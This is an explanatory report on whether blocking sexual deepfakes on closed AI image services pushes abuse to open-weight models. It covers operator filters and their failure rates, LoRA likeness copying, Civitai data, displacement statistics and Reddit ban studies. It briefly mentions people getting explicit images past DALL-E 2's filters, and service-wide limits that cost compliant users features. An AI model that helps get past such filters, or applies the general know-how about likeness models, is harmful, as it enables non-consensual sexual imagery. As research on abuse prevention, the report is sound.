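# Does restricting closed AI image services move abuse to open-weight models?

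## What are closed services, open-weight models and displacement?

Image generators are AI models that produce pictures from a written request, a photograph or both. Some people use them to make sexual images of others without their consent. Companies that run generators on their own servers have responded by blocking such requests for every customer. People disagree about whether the blocks reduce the number of these images or only lead people to make them with other tools.

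If a mainstream chatbot blocks a man's request to remove the clothes from a photograph of a colleague, he can give up or try another mainstream service, hoping its filters are weaker. He can pay a website built to make such images. He can also download an image model and run it on his own computer, where no company sees the request. With enough patience, he could make the image by hand in photo-editing software.

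The chatbot in this example is a closed service, meaning that people can reach the AI model only through its operator's website, app or programming interface. This lets the operator filter requests and ban accounts. The downloaded model is an open-weight model. A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training that determine what it produces. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) make the same distinction in *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford study of downloadable image models. In their account, the developer of a closed model controls every use of it, while people can use an open model without the developer's oversight. Midjourney and the image tools in OpenAI's ChatGPT are closed. Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, and Flux, from Black Forest Labs, are well-known open-weight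 image models.

A sexual deepfake is a synthetic sexual image or video of an identifiable person, made without consent. AI CSAM is child sexual abuse material that someone has made or altered with generative AI. A fake nude of a schoolgirl is both, but the people who make the two kinds of image can differ a good deal. *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline for child abuse imagery, describes dark-web forums of committed offenders who train their own models. It also describes cases in Spain and Romania in which schoolboys made fake nudes of girls they knew. Evidence about how committed offenders respond to a blocked tool may be of little use in predicting how schoolboys would respond.

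### Where an operator can intervene

The operator of a closed service has several chances to stop the man in the example. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document for one of the company's 2026 image generators, describes three checks. A language model first reads the written request and refuses it if it breaks policy. A separate monitoring model then examines any uploaded picture together with the text, because a harmless holiday photograph may come with a harmful instruction. If generation goes ahead, the monitor checks the finished image before the user sees it.

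OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. When the main model was given sexual prompts, the system blocked 89.1% of attempts, produced a harmless image in 10.4%, and produced a forbidden image in 0.52%, or about one in 200. These are OpenAI's own automated measurements, and they do not isolate sexual deepfakes. OpenAI puts "compromising depictions of real people" in a miscellaneous category, where the failure rate was 1.64%. The test also used a fixed set of prompts, so it does not measure how often a determined person would succeed by repeatedly rephrasing a request.

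Uploads also go through checks for child abuse material. One is perceptual hash matching, which OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind* explains as making a digital fingerprint of an image and comparing it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. This finds only material that is already catalogued, so OpenAI adds a classifier, a program that estimates whether an unfamiliar image is abuse material. Neither check would catch the colleague's photograph, which is an ordinary picture of a clothed adult, so the operator has to judge the request and the result.

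Operators can also act afterwards, because they keep records. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes human reviewers who examine what the classifiers flag, bans for anyone who tries to generate or upload child abuse material, and investigators who look for banned users who open new accounts. OpenAI also reports such users to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house that passes reports to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 of these reports for January to June 2026. The figure for the same months of 2024 was 947, according to a letter to two US senators from OpenAI's head of policy for the US and Canada (Park, 2024). The increase does not measure growth in the number of offenders, because OpenAI may file several reports on one user or one file, as it explains in an earlier child-safety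 report. More customers and better detection would also raise the number.

When the model runs on the user's own machine, these points of control disappear. There is no account to ban, nobody else sees the prompt, the uploaded photograph or the output, and the only log is on the user's disk. A developer may ship a filter with the model, but Hawkins and colleagues note that such filters often fail because users can run the model without them. The developer can still take precautions before release, such as removing sexual pictures from the training data, but users can undo much of this with further training. Police can still seize a computer if they have a reason to examine it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised by the sustainable-development institute IISD, states that AI misuse in general is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

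A model can run on a remote server whether or not its weights are public. The Internet Watch Foundation defines cloud-based models by where they run, and includes both open and closed models. A company that sells access to an open-weight model on its own servers can read prompts and ban customers, just as OpenAI can, though it may choose not to.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and model hubs

People with ordinary purposes choose open-weight models largely because they can modify them. They can fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of someone who trains a general image model further on photographs of cows to get a fine-tuned variant that makes better pictures of livestock. The same procedure can teach a model a style of drawing, a type of sexual content or the face of a particular woman.

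Conventional fine-tuning adjusts all the model's parameters, which takes a lot of computing power and yields a new file as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids both. A layer of a model is in essence a large table of numbers, W. LoRA leaves W frozen and trains two much thinner tables, A and B, whose product serves as a correction:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B has 1,000 rows and ten columns, and A has ten rows and 1,000 columns. W then holds a million numbers, while B and A together hold 20,000, or 2% as many. The person training the model needs to store and adjust only those 20,000. The result is a small add-on file that does nothing alone but changes the base model's behaviour when a user loads the two together.

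This has made it easy to copy a person's likeness. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of fake nudes on the message board 4chan, reports that a couple of dozen photographs can be enough. Many people who have never been famous have that many online. Hawkins and colleagues found that consumer hardware is sufficient.

It has also made the result hard to withdraw. When the operator of a closed service finds a flaw, it changes the model on its own servers for every customer. A website can delete its copy of a LoRA file, but copies that people have already downloaded keep working offline with downloaded base models, and their owners can pass them on privately. The Internet Watch Foundation describes the files as highly resilient to removal for this reason. The think tank CFG writes in *Beyond the binary* that open-weight models cannot be contained after release either. The foundation's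 analysts also report that some newer models can reproduce a child's likeness without a LoRA file, so deleting every such file would not remove that ability.

Most people who use a fine-tuned variant got it from a model hub rather than training it themselves. A model hub is a website where users upload and download models and variants; the main examples for images are Civitai and Hugging Face. Users can search for files by tag and description, and hubs often show sample pictures and download counts. Hawkins and colleagues identified almost 35,000 variants on these hubs that depicted identifiable people. A hub's operator can delete a file or ban its uploader, but cannot see what people do with a file after downloading it. Download counts are therefore a poor guide to how many abusive images exist, because one download might produce none or thousands.

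People can use a nudify app without knowing any of this. It is a website, bot or app used mainly to turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The customer uploads a picture, perhaps pays, and gets an image back without dealing with the model or the hardware. The operator could technically intervene at every point where OpenAI can, but its business is fulfilling the requests that OpenAI blocks. Pressure therefore has to come from the companies it depends on. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a map of the technology behind AI-made intimate images, includes web hosts, sign-in services and payment processors among them.

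### Restriction and displacement

A service-wide restriction is a limit placed on all users of a service because some of them misused it, unlike a ban, which applies to the person who broke the rules. Park described two such limits in a December 2024 letter. OpenAI barred erotic images across all its tools, including images of people who do not exist. It also allowed only some users to upload pictures of real people when it released its video generator, Sora. The Sora limit fits the definition a little loosely, since OpenAI imposed it at launch to prevent misuse it expected. Park acknowledged that artists had found the upload feature valuable. A compliant user is someone who uses the service within its rules and the law, such as an artist who wants to animate a consenting model's photograph. Many such artists lost the feature because of what other people might do with it.

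The filters behind these limits apply to many ordinary requests. OpenAI says it produces more than 3 billion images a week, though The Next Web notes that nobody has independently audited this figure. At that volume, even a very low rate of mistaken refusals would affect many people.

Displacement is abuse that occurs in one place only because a restriction blocked it in another. Suppose the man with the colleague's photograph already used a nudify app every week and tried the chatbot out of curiosity. His next visit to the app is not displacement, because he would have gone anyway. Identifying displacement therefore requires knowing what would have happened without the restriction (the counterfactual), which nobody observes directly. A restriction may also have the opposite effect and reduce abuse in places that nobody restricted, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. This could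 happen if a refusal made the man realise that what he wanted was abusive, and he dropped the idea altogether.

If displacement occurs, it can take four forms, which differ in the effort, skill and money they require. Moving to another closed service takes almost no effort, but it works only if the second operator is laxer than the first, and the user leaves a record with both. Using a nudify app takes some searching and usually money, but no skill. To use an open-weight model, the user has to install software, find suitable files and have a capable enough computer, but can then work privately and make as many attempts as they like. Older methods such as photo editing need no AI. Hawkins and colleagues point out that people used Photoshop to make fake intimate images long before image generators existed, although each convincing picture took time and practice.

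Some tools don't fit neatly into one category. The Internet Watch Foundation describes the case of Hugh Nelson, convicted in Britain in 2024, who used a 3D-modelling program with a built-in AI function to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. A nudify app may also run an open-weight model on its server. Displacement concerns the route a person takes, so someone who pays for such an app has moved to a nudify app, whatever software it runs.

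### The two rival claims

Supporters of service-wide restrictions argue that the restrictions prevent abuse by adding effort and risk. On this view, many people who ask a chatbot for a fake nude do so because they already have the tool open. Some will give up if they have to search for an alternative, pay for one or learn to install a model, and a closed service that keeps records may deter people who fear being identified. Internet Watch Foundation analysts lend the argument indirect support by saying that easier tools have widened the pool of potential perpetrators. One could infer that harder tools would narrow the pool, but people who have learned that fake nudes are possible may not forget it when one tool closes.

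The opposing claim is that restrictions mostly move the abuse to open-weight models and leave compliant users worse off. Alternatives are easy to find, and *From Celebrities to Anyone* describes the barrier to making such images as remarkably low. Someone who switches to a private model may make far more images than he would have requested from a chatbot, with no operator to notice. A compliant artist, meanwhile, loses a feature and is unlikely to install an open-weight model to get it back if she chose the closed service for its convenience.

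Both claims could be true of different people. Neither applies to people who have never used a closed service, because a new filter on that service cannot deter or displace them. This group could be important, since the Internet Watch Foundation has seen some offender forums warn members away from cloud-based tools for fear of being traced. For everyone else, the disagreement is about how many people carry on after a refusal and how much they then produce. OpenAI's figures do not cover what users do after a refusal. Hawkins and colleagues studied files on a model hub and cannot tell whether the people who downloaded them ever tried a chatbot. The strongest research on displacement covers model hubs, a deepfake forum and a law, and it does not track users who leave a closed service either.

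## How can displacement be told apart from growth?

Nobody has followed individual users after they left a closed service, so researchers have to look for displacement in the total amount of abuse. Suppose a company blocks sexual deepfakes in March, and by September a hotline is finding twice as many deepfakes made with open-weight models as in March. Some of the extra images may come from people the block turned away, but the number might also have doubled without the block, for several ordinary reasons.

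### Other reasons for a rise

Open-weight tools keep getting better and easier to use, so people who gave up on them last year may succeed this year. New models also attract people who have never made a sexual deepfake with any other tool. Newer models that can copy a child's likeness without a LoRA file save every offender a step, including those who avoid cloud-based tools for fear of being traced. If those offenders make more images after a chatbot tightens its filter, the filter did not cause the increase.

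Counting methods can change too. A hotline that hires more analysts, or starts searching a forum it used to ignore, will find more images even if offenders are making the same number. Analysts may also get better at recognising AI-made images, which moves files from one statistical category to another. The steep rise in OpenAI's reports to the American clearing house is ambiguous for the same reason.

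The timing of a restriction can also make displacement hard to measure. A company may tighten its filters because abuse is surging and newspapers are writing about it. The surge will probably show up in other tools as well, and more people will learn from the coverage that such images are possible. Other events in the same month can lower the count. If a model hub deletes thousands of abusive files just after a chatbot adds a filter, a flat total could hide displacement.

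### The weighted displacement quotient

Criminologists have the same problem with burglary. If police secure one housing estate and burglaries rise in the next, the burglars may have moved, or burglary may have been rising across the whole city. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient to deal with this. It compares the restricted place and the likely destination with a third place, the control, which shows the general trend. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, a reference page for police analysts, gives the formula. With simpler letters it reads:

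WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A is the count in the restricted place, B the count in the likely destination and C the count in the control. The subscript 0 means before the restriction and 1 means after it.

In a hypothetical case, A is a closed service that has just blocked sexual deepfakes, B is a group of open-weight models, and C is a comparable source of abuse that the block could not have affected.

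| | Before | After | Expected after, if it had followed C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, restricted service | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 1,000 fewer |
| B, likely destination | 500 | 800 | 600 | 200 more |
| C, control | 1,000 | 1,200 | | |

The top of the formula is 800/1,200 − 500/1,000, or about 0.167. The bottom is 200/1,200 − 1,000/1,000, or about −0.833. Dividing the top by the bottom gives −0.2.

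The control grew by 20%, so without the restriction the expected counts were 1,200 items at A and 600 at B. The restriction therefore prevented 1,000 items at A, and 200 more than expected appeared at B. The quotient is 200 divided by 1,000, with a minus sign to mark displacement, which means that one item appeared at B for every five prevented at A. In a plain before-and-after count, the restriction would seem to have caused all 300 extra items at B and prevented only 800 at A. The Center's page also includes the total net effect, which subtracts the displaced items from the prevented ones and is 800 here.

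According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, a quotient between −1 and 0 means that some crime moved but the restriction still had a net benefit. A quotient below −1 means that displacement cancelled the gain. A positive quotient indicates diffusion of benefits, because the destination also improved relative to the control, and a quotient above +1 means it improved more than the restricted place did. Zero means there is no sign of displacement or diffusion. The quotient weights all items equally, although one image can be far more harmful than another.

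These readings assume that the restriction worked. Bowers and Johnson require that crime fell in the target area before anyone attributes changes elsewhere to the scheme. Without that condition, a rise in abuse could be mistaken for diffusion of benefits. If abuse at A and B both rose faster than at C, the formula would divide one positive number by another and give a positive result, just as it would if abuse had fallen at both relative to C.

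### Choosing the control

The answer depends heavily on C. With the same counts for A and B as in the example, if the control had stayed at 1,000, the quotient would be −0.375 and displacement would look nearly twice as large. If the control had risen to 1,600, the quotient would be zero, and at 2,000 it would be about +0.11. An analyst could report displacement, no effect or diffusion of benefits from the same figures for the closed service and the open models.

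Finding a good control for image abuse is hard. One option is downloads of ordinary fine-tuned variants, such as those for landscapes or drawing styles. These would reflect better software and a growing hobby, but not a rise in demand for sexual deepfakes. Abuse made with another kind of tool would reflect that demand, but people blocked at A might switch to that tool too. The control would then rise because of the restriction, and some of the displacement would be counted as background growth. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette 2009), a guide for police published by the US Justice Department, warns against this kind of contamination.

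Wheeler and Ratcliffe (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, recommend checking that the control and the restricted place followed similar trends in the years before the change. Two series that rose together for three years would make a more convincing comparison than two with similar totals in a single year. Researchers who studied a closed deepfake forum used a synthetic control, a comparison series built from a weighted mix of others.

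Wheeler and Ratcliffe also note that the quotient has no margin of error and that its ratios vary greatly when counts are small. They propose a measure based on differences instead, which adds the change at A minus the change at A's control to the change at B minus the change at a second control matched to B. If the counts behave like independent random events, the variance of the result is the sum of all eight counts. In an example adapted from a scheme to cut crime in rented housing in Lancashire, with made-up figures for the second control, the estimate was 118 fewer crimes, with a 95% interval from 40 to 196. With only about five crimes per area in each period, a scheme would have to prevent more than 12 crimes, which is close to impossible, before the test could distinguish its effect from chance.

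Deepfake uploads are unlikely to be independent events, because one person can upload several hundred in an evening and nobody may upload any the next week. Wheeler and Ratcliffe acknowledge that false alarms occur when counts vary more than their model assumes, and a few prolific uploaders would be enough to cause one here.

### What crime-prevention research found

Guerette summarises his and Kate Bowers's review of 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to reform the offender. Many of the evaluations looked for more than one form of displacement, which gave 572 separate examinations. Displacement appeared in 26% of those examinations and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

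| What offenders might change | Times examined | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

In the 13 studies with data to compare the amounts, where crime moved to another place, less of it moved than the measure prevented. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) later reviewed policing focused on particular places in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*. They also concluded that displacement is far from inevitable and that diffusion of benefits is more likely.

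This is good evidence that blocked crime doesn't always move, but the headline figures are less reassuring about image generators than they look. The near tie between displacement and diffusion depends on the studies of place. Displacement appears in 28% of the other 300 examinations, and diffusion in 17%. Someone who swaps a chatbot for a downloaded model is changing method, and the review has only 49 examinations of that. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* also explains that two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is weaker than showing that either occurred. Guerette adds that offenders sometimes move where nobody can detect them, for instance to another jurisdiction or to internet fraud, so the reviews may undercount displacement.

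Guerette's account of who moves may be more useful than the averages. He says it depends on how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and whether other opportunities are nearby. A casual shoplifter will not cross town because the local shop has installed better security, while a career criminal or an addict may well look for another way. When new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had turned to a range of other crimes. By the same reasoning, a schoolboy who tried a chatbot on impulse should be easier to stop than a man who already trains his own models. He cautions that much of this theory remains untested.

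### What happened after online bans

Studies of online bans are closer to the subject because banned users can reach an alternative without leaving home. In 2015 the discussion site Reddit closed several communities for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate and the racist forum r/CoonTown. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) used more than 100 million posts and comments to examine what the members did next. Many moved to other communities on Reddit, but hate speech in those communities did not change significantly. This is evidence against displacement within Reddit, but it does not show what happened to people who left the site, who are the better parallel for someone who abandons a chatbot.

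In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. Reddit had banned r/Incels in 2017 and stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in 2020, and leading members of both set up the new sites. The researchers collected over 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. They fitted one straight line to daily activity on Reddit and another to daily activity on the new site, and measured the jump between them, leaving out the 15 days on either side of the move. The method has no separate control, so it uses each community's earlier trend as the counterfactual.

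The drop in daily posts equalled 55% of the earlier average for The_Donald and 73% for Incels. Active users and newcomers fell as well. But the people who remained seemed more active, which would be worrying if the ban had caused it. Over 120 days, the average member of r/The_Donald had written 37 posts on Reddit, while the average member of the new site wrote 73.

The explanation lies mostly in which users moved. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched 8,651 people who used the same name on both versions of The_Donald, about a fifth of the new site's users. These people had averaged 127 posts each on Reddit, far above the norm, and most of the heavier posters among them wrote less after the move. Among the busiest quarter of these users, activity fell to about a quarter of its earlier level. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because people selected for being unusually busy over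 four months tend to be less busy over the next four. Still, the result does not support the idea that the ban made the most devoted users more active.

Less encouragingly, the share of toxic posts, as scored by an automated classifier, rose by about 32% among matched users of The_Donald who had posted something toxic both before and after. The change for Incels was not statistically significant. The researchers say they cannot tell whether half as much activity that is 10% more toxic would be an improvement.

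Comparisons of image tools can mislead in the same way. If people with open-weight models make fifty times as many abusive images as people with chatbots, this may only be because the heaviest users chose open-weight models in the first place.

### Where the comparison with image generators fails

The ban studies concern communities that moved to a new site. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the fall in activity partly to the loss of Reddit's audience, because new people could no longer stumble on the group. A man who makes fake nudes of a colleague for himself needs no audience, so he doesn't face that loss when he switches to a private model. The comparison with banned communities works better for people who make sexual deepfakes to post on forums, since they depend on other users.

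Crime research also relies on places that police can watch. If burglars move to the next estate, residents there report burglaries, and officers can patrol it. In Guerette's method, the analyst marks out a fairly small area where displaced crime would probably go, because a few extra crimes are hard to notice in a large total. A downloaded model has no such location. It may be on any of millions of computers, and no authority can keep watch over it or shut it down. Researchers can watch model hubs and forums, where people get files or show results, but the images are made elsewhere.

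Volume also differs, because a burglar's time limits the number of burglaries, while a person with a private model can leave it running. Suppose the 1,000 items prevented in the earlier example would have come from 500 people making two each. If 495 of them give up, and the other five switch to open-weight models and make 300 each, 1,500 displaced items appear at B. The quotient is then −1.5, although the restriction stopped 99% of the people. Counts of people and counts of images can therefore support opposite conclusions, and a study that reports only one may mislead.

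Guerette notes that displacement can also emerge gradually, and that most evaluations follow a measure for less than two years. Someone who cannot install an open-weight model now may be able to use one months later if a simpler program becomes available.

### The data an ideal study would need

An ideal study would start with the closed service introducing its filter at different times for similar groups of users, preferably assigned at random, so that users without the filter yet could serve as the control. Delaying the filter is hard to defend ethically when the company knows that this will let some abuse through. Researchers would also need the company's records of refused requests to see how many people tried, how often they had succeeded before and whether they came back.

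To tell displacement from growth, researchers would have to follow the same people from closed services to other tools. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could do this for some users who kept their usernames when they moved, but people can run a model on a home computer without a username. Volunteers could let researchers record which websites they visit, which might show visits to a nudify app or a model hub. These records would not show what someone made with a downloaded model, and people who make sexual deepfakes have good reason not to volunteer.

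Finally, the researchers would need a count of images made with each kind of tool, including images nobody shared, over a period long enough to show the trend before the restriction. Hotlines could improve the count of public images by searching the same places for the same number of hours each month and publishing both figures. Private images could not be counted, except those police find on seized computers.

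If a chatbot refuses two men on the same day, one may give up while the other installs an open-weight model, makes hundreds of images and shows them to nobody. The operator's log would contain one refusal for each man, and no other record would distinguish them unless somebody searched the second man's computer.

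## Did sexual deepfakes move to open image models or start there?

OpenAI barred sexual images when it previewed DALL-E 2, its first image generator for outside users, in April 2022. A comparable open-weight model came out four months later. This order does not fit a move from closed services to open models, in which people would first have made sexual deepfakes with closed services, and use of open models would have risen after operators tightened their rules.

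Fake sexual images, and demand for them, existed before either closed or open text-to-image models. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that AI tools for nudifying photographs became noticeably more available from about 2017. Online communities devoted to fake pornography wrote and shared some of the software. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) cite a 2019 report by the company Deeptrace, which found that 96% of deepfake content online was pornographic.

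### Rules at launch

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page prohibits violent, adult and political content and describes filters on text prompts and uploaded images. OpenAI also removed sexual images from the model's training data and, according to Kamachee and colleagues, blocked celebrities' names.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had made more than 3 million images about a month into the preview. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, which is at most about 15 violations of any kind per 100,000 such images. The rate is a poor guide to how the general public would have behaved, because OpenAI had started with a small group of trusted users. It also excludes violations that the detection system missed.

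OpenAI was then planning to admit up to 1,000 people a week to DALL-E 2 from a waiting list, and it opened a beta version in July. In August, Stability AI, Runway and researchers at LMU Munich released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, so abusers had little time to settle on DALL-E 2 first. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual deepfakes of particular individuals, although researchers got some explicit images past its filters.

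Stable Diffusion's developers had trained it on LAION-5B, a huge and loosely curated collection of web images that included pornography. In September, a method called DreamBooth let people teach an image model one person's face from a handful of photographs. Civitai opened in November, and the first variant with its "Celebrity" tag appeared that month. ActiveFence, a company that tracks online abuse, estimated that discussion threads about making sexual fakes of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023, according to Kamachee and colleagues.

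| Date | Release | Type | Relevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Closed | Ban on adult content, filtered training data |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion 1.0 | Open-weight | Pornography in the training data, removable filter |
| November 2022 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Open-weight | Filtered training data |
| July 2023 | Stable Diffusion XL | Open-weight | No published details on explicit training images |
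| October 2023 | DALL-E 3 | Closed | Filters on requests, including public figures' names |
| August 2024 | Flux | Open-weight | Better images, cheap fine-tuning |
| 2025 | Wan 2.x (video) | Open-weight | One sentence on data filtering in the Wan 2.1 report |

DALL-E 2 thus had almost no abusive users to lose. But a ban can also displace people who never used the service for abuse. Suppose a man in late 2022 wanted a fake nude, learned that DALL-E 2 would not make one and installed Stable Diffusion. The ban displaced him if he would have used DALL-E 2 had OpenAI allowed it. However, a DALL-E 2 that made fake nudes on request would probably also have attracted many people who would never install a model. The total number of fake nudes could therefore easily have been higher without the ban, though release dates cannot settle this.

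This early record also covers only OpenAI. Another service that tolerated sexual images at first and tightened its rules later could have sent existing users elsewhere.

### Stable Diffusion 2 and the users who kept version 1

Stability AI did add restrictions after earlier versions were already out, but to an open-weight model. When it released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, it announced that it had filtered adult images out of the training data. Kamachee and colleagues quote Reddit users who complained that the new version was poor at celebrities and sexual content, and one who wrote that people had abandoned it for that reason. The researchers then counted Civitai search results for three generations of the model.

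| | Version 1.x | Version 2.x | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results for sexual images | over 179,000 | 128 | over 300,000 |
| Variants tagged as sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual variants per ordinary variant | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

Sexual variants fell by 99.5%, from 37,075 for the first generation of Stable Diffusion to 186 for Stable Diffusion 2. The ratios of sexual to ordinary variants imply that ordinary ones fell almost as steeply, by 98.8%, from roughly 76,000 to 930. The filter may have caused the fall in ordinary variants too, if hobbyists who wanted nudes rejected the new version and others followed them. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design or in users' preferences may have contributed. The fall in the ratio, from 0.49 to 0.20, is better evidence that filtering reduced sexual use in particular.

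People who disliked the new version could keep using the old one, because Stability AI could not withdraw it. Hawkins and colleagues report that version 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face around the end of 2024, over two years after the first release, compared with 1.1 million for Flux.

Kamachee and colleagues think that Stability AI went back to training on explicit images with Stable Diffusion XL in 2023. They infer this from how people used the model, because its technical report does not cover the point.

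### Models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues studied the metadata of files on Civitai and Hugging Face (names, tags, descriptions, dates and download counts). For ethical reasons, they generated no images. They first looked for Civitai variants tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439, which had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since November 2022. Four in five were LoRA files. Uploaders used the tag loosely, including for a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

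A small group of the 2,804 uploaders posted many of the files. One posted 975, and about half posted only one.

The researchers hand-labelled 15,349 variants from both hubs, using each variant's name and description. All had Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names and were not too obscure. The researchers judged that 2,083 were meant to depict real people, and 96% of those depicted women.

New "Celebrity" uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. In the labelled sample, 29% of Flux variants depicted real people, compared with 7% of Stable Diffusion variants. The Flux files of real people had collected about 722,000 downloads on Civitai in roughly five months. The equivalent Stable Diffusion files had 759,000, although some could have been on the site for two years. Of the Flux LoRAs uploaded to Civitai in December, 44.3% were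 made to depict real people.

The figures for Flux may exaggerate the change. A Civitai file needed at least 250 downloads to enter the labelled sample, and files from December had only a few weeks to reach that number. If likenesses of actresses attract downloads faster than, say, watercolour styles, they would be overrepresented in December. Uploaders may also have seen less need to put "Stable Diffusion" in a file's name when the model had few open rivals. Neither problem affects the jump in August, because it appears in the full set of tagged files.

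It is much less clear what people did with the files, because a download doesn't show whether someone made images or whether those images were sexual. About 14.5% of the celebrity variants had a suggestive tag, but fewer than 0.4% had an openly explicit one. In the labelled sample, 257 of the 2,083 deepfake variants also met the researchers' criteria for sexual content, usually because they depicted performers in pornography.

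These counts could also be too low. Civitai allowed models of real people until May 2025, but it already prohibited sexual pictures of them on its pages, so uploaders had a reason not to state a sexual purpose, though some descriptions hinted at one. The counts exclude files that people exchanged privately.

### Images and paid requests on Civitai

Wagner and Cetinic collected metadata on 40,630,560 images and 231,252 models posted to Civitai from November 2022 to December 2024. They found 33,804 add-on files, mostly LoRAs, that the site had marked as copying a real person, about 15% of all add-on files. Hawkins and colleagues searched the same site and, as expected, found a similar number. This confirms how many files there were but not how people used them. The files depicted at least 16,078 different people. Actors were the most common targets, followed among women by performers in pornography.

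Images posted on Civitai became more explicit. The site rated 41% of them above its safest level in January 2023 and 80% by the end of 2024. That category includes revealing clothes and mild violence as well as pornography. Few of the images were probably sexual deepfakes, because the site didn't allow them, so the figures are more useful as a sign of what people wanted to make with open models than as a measure of deepfakes.

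Civitai grew from about 860 new images a day to almost 179,000, and ordinary images can serve as a rough control for that growth. Together, these totals and the percentages imply that ordinary images grew about 70-fold and the rest about 400-fold. Civitai's growing popularity alone cannot explain that gap. Some of it could come from people whom closed services had refused, but it could equally come from the specialised tools that Civitai's users were building for one another. When Wagner and Cetinic prompted the site's ten most downloaded full models for a picture of a woman, with no further instructions, the results were mostly nude, while men often appeared in professional clothes. The bias was weaker in the original Stable Diffusion models, from which most of the ten derived.

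Paid requests show more directly what people wanted. Civitai users could post a "bounty", offering site currency to anyone who made what they described. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA, which the buyer could reuse indefinitely, and 30% asked for finished images. Nearly half of the requests were explicit, and by September 2024 explicit requests made up more than half of the weekly total. The average reward for an explicit request was about $6.

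Requests for likenesses of real people were much rarer. Ghosh and colleagues identified 323, including 289 for women and 31 for men. Only 24 were openly explicit, though a buyer could later use an innocent likeness to make sexual images. In three requests the buyer claimed to be the person depicted, and in a fourth the buyer said it was his wife. The researchers note that such claims are hard to verify.

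Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, the same month that Flux came out. Some of the jump in celebrity uploads could therefore have come from people who made files themselves because they could no longer request them. But there were too few of these bounties to explain much of the jump. They averaged about 21 a month over the whole period, while celebrity uploads reached almost 2,400 a month. Users also kept posting bounties for real people after the ban.

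Like the download counts, the bounties do not reveal whether anyone had first tried a closed service.

### A few open video models

Kamachee and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in video. They chose ten families of open-weight video models, each with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. They counted how often each family appeared in searches of Civitai and of six Reddit forums, three of which were for sexual content. They used sexual video in general as a stand-in for sexual deepfakes, which they could not count separately.

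Stable Video Diffusion and Alibaba's Wan 2.x together received 86% of the hits on the sexual forums and 40% on the ordinary forums. Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos that the researchers counted on Civitai and 91% of the other videos. Civitai users seem to have chosen Wan for sexual video largely because they used it for almost all video.

Of the discussions the researchers found on the sexual forums, 12.7% were about Grok Imagine, a closed generator whose owner, xAI, deliberately allowed sexual video. Some people will evidently use a closed service for sexual material if its operator permits it. This makes it harder to argue that everyone who makes such material with open models would still choose them if closed services allowed it.

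### Safeguards that developers can build in

Kamachee and colleagues argue that a developer foreseeably contributes to harm if it trains a photorealistic video model without effectively filtering out sexual images, adds too few safeguards after training and then publishes the weights.

Data filtering has the longest record. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* compares two copies of an earlier image model, GLIDE, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit images when asked for explicit content. However, OpenAI discarded about 5% of its dataset, and most of those images broke no rule. The filter also reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, compared with 6% for "man". In GLIDE, filtering had strengthened an existing bias, so requests for a chief executive produced almost only men. OpenAI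 largely corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training.

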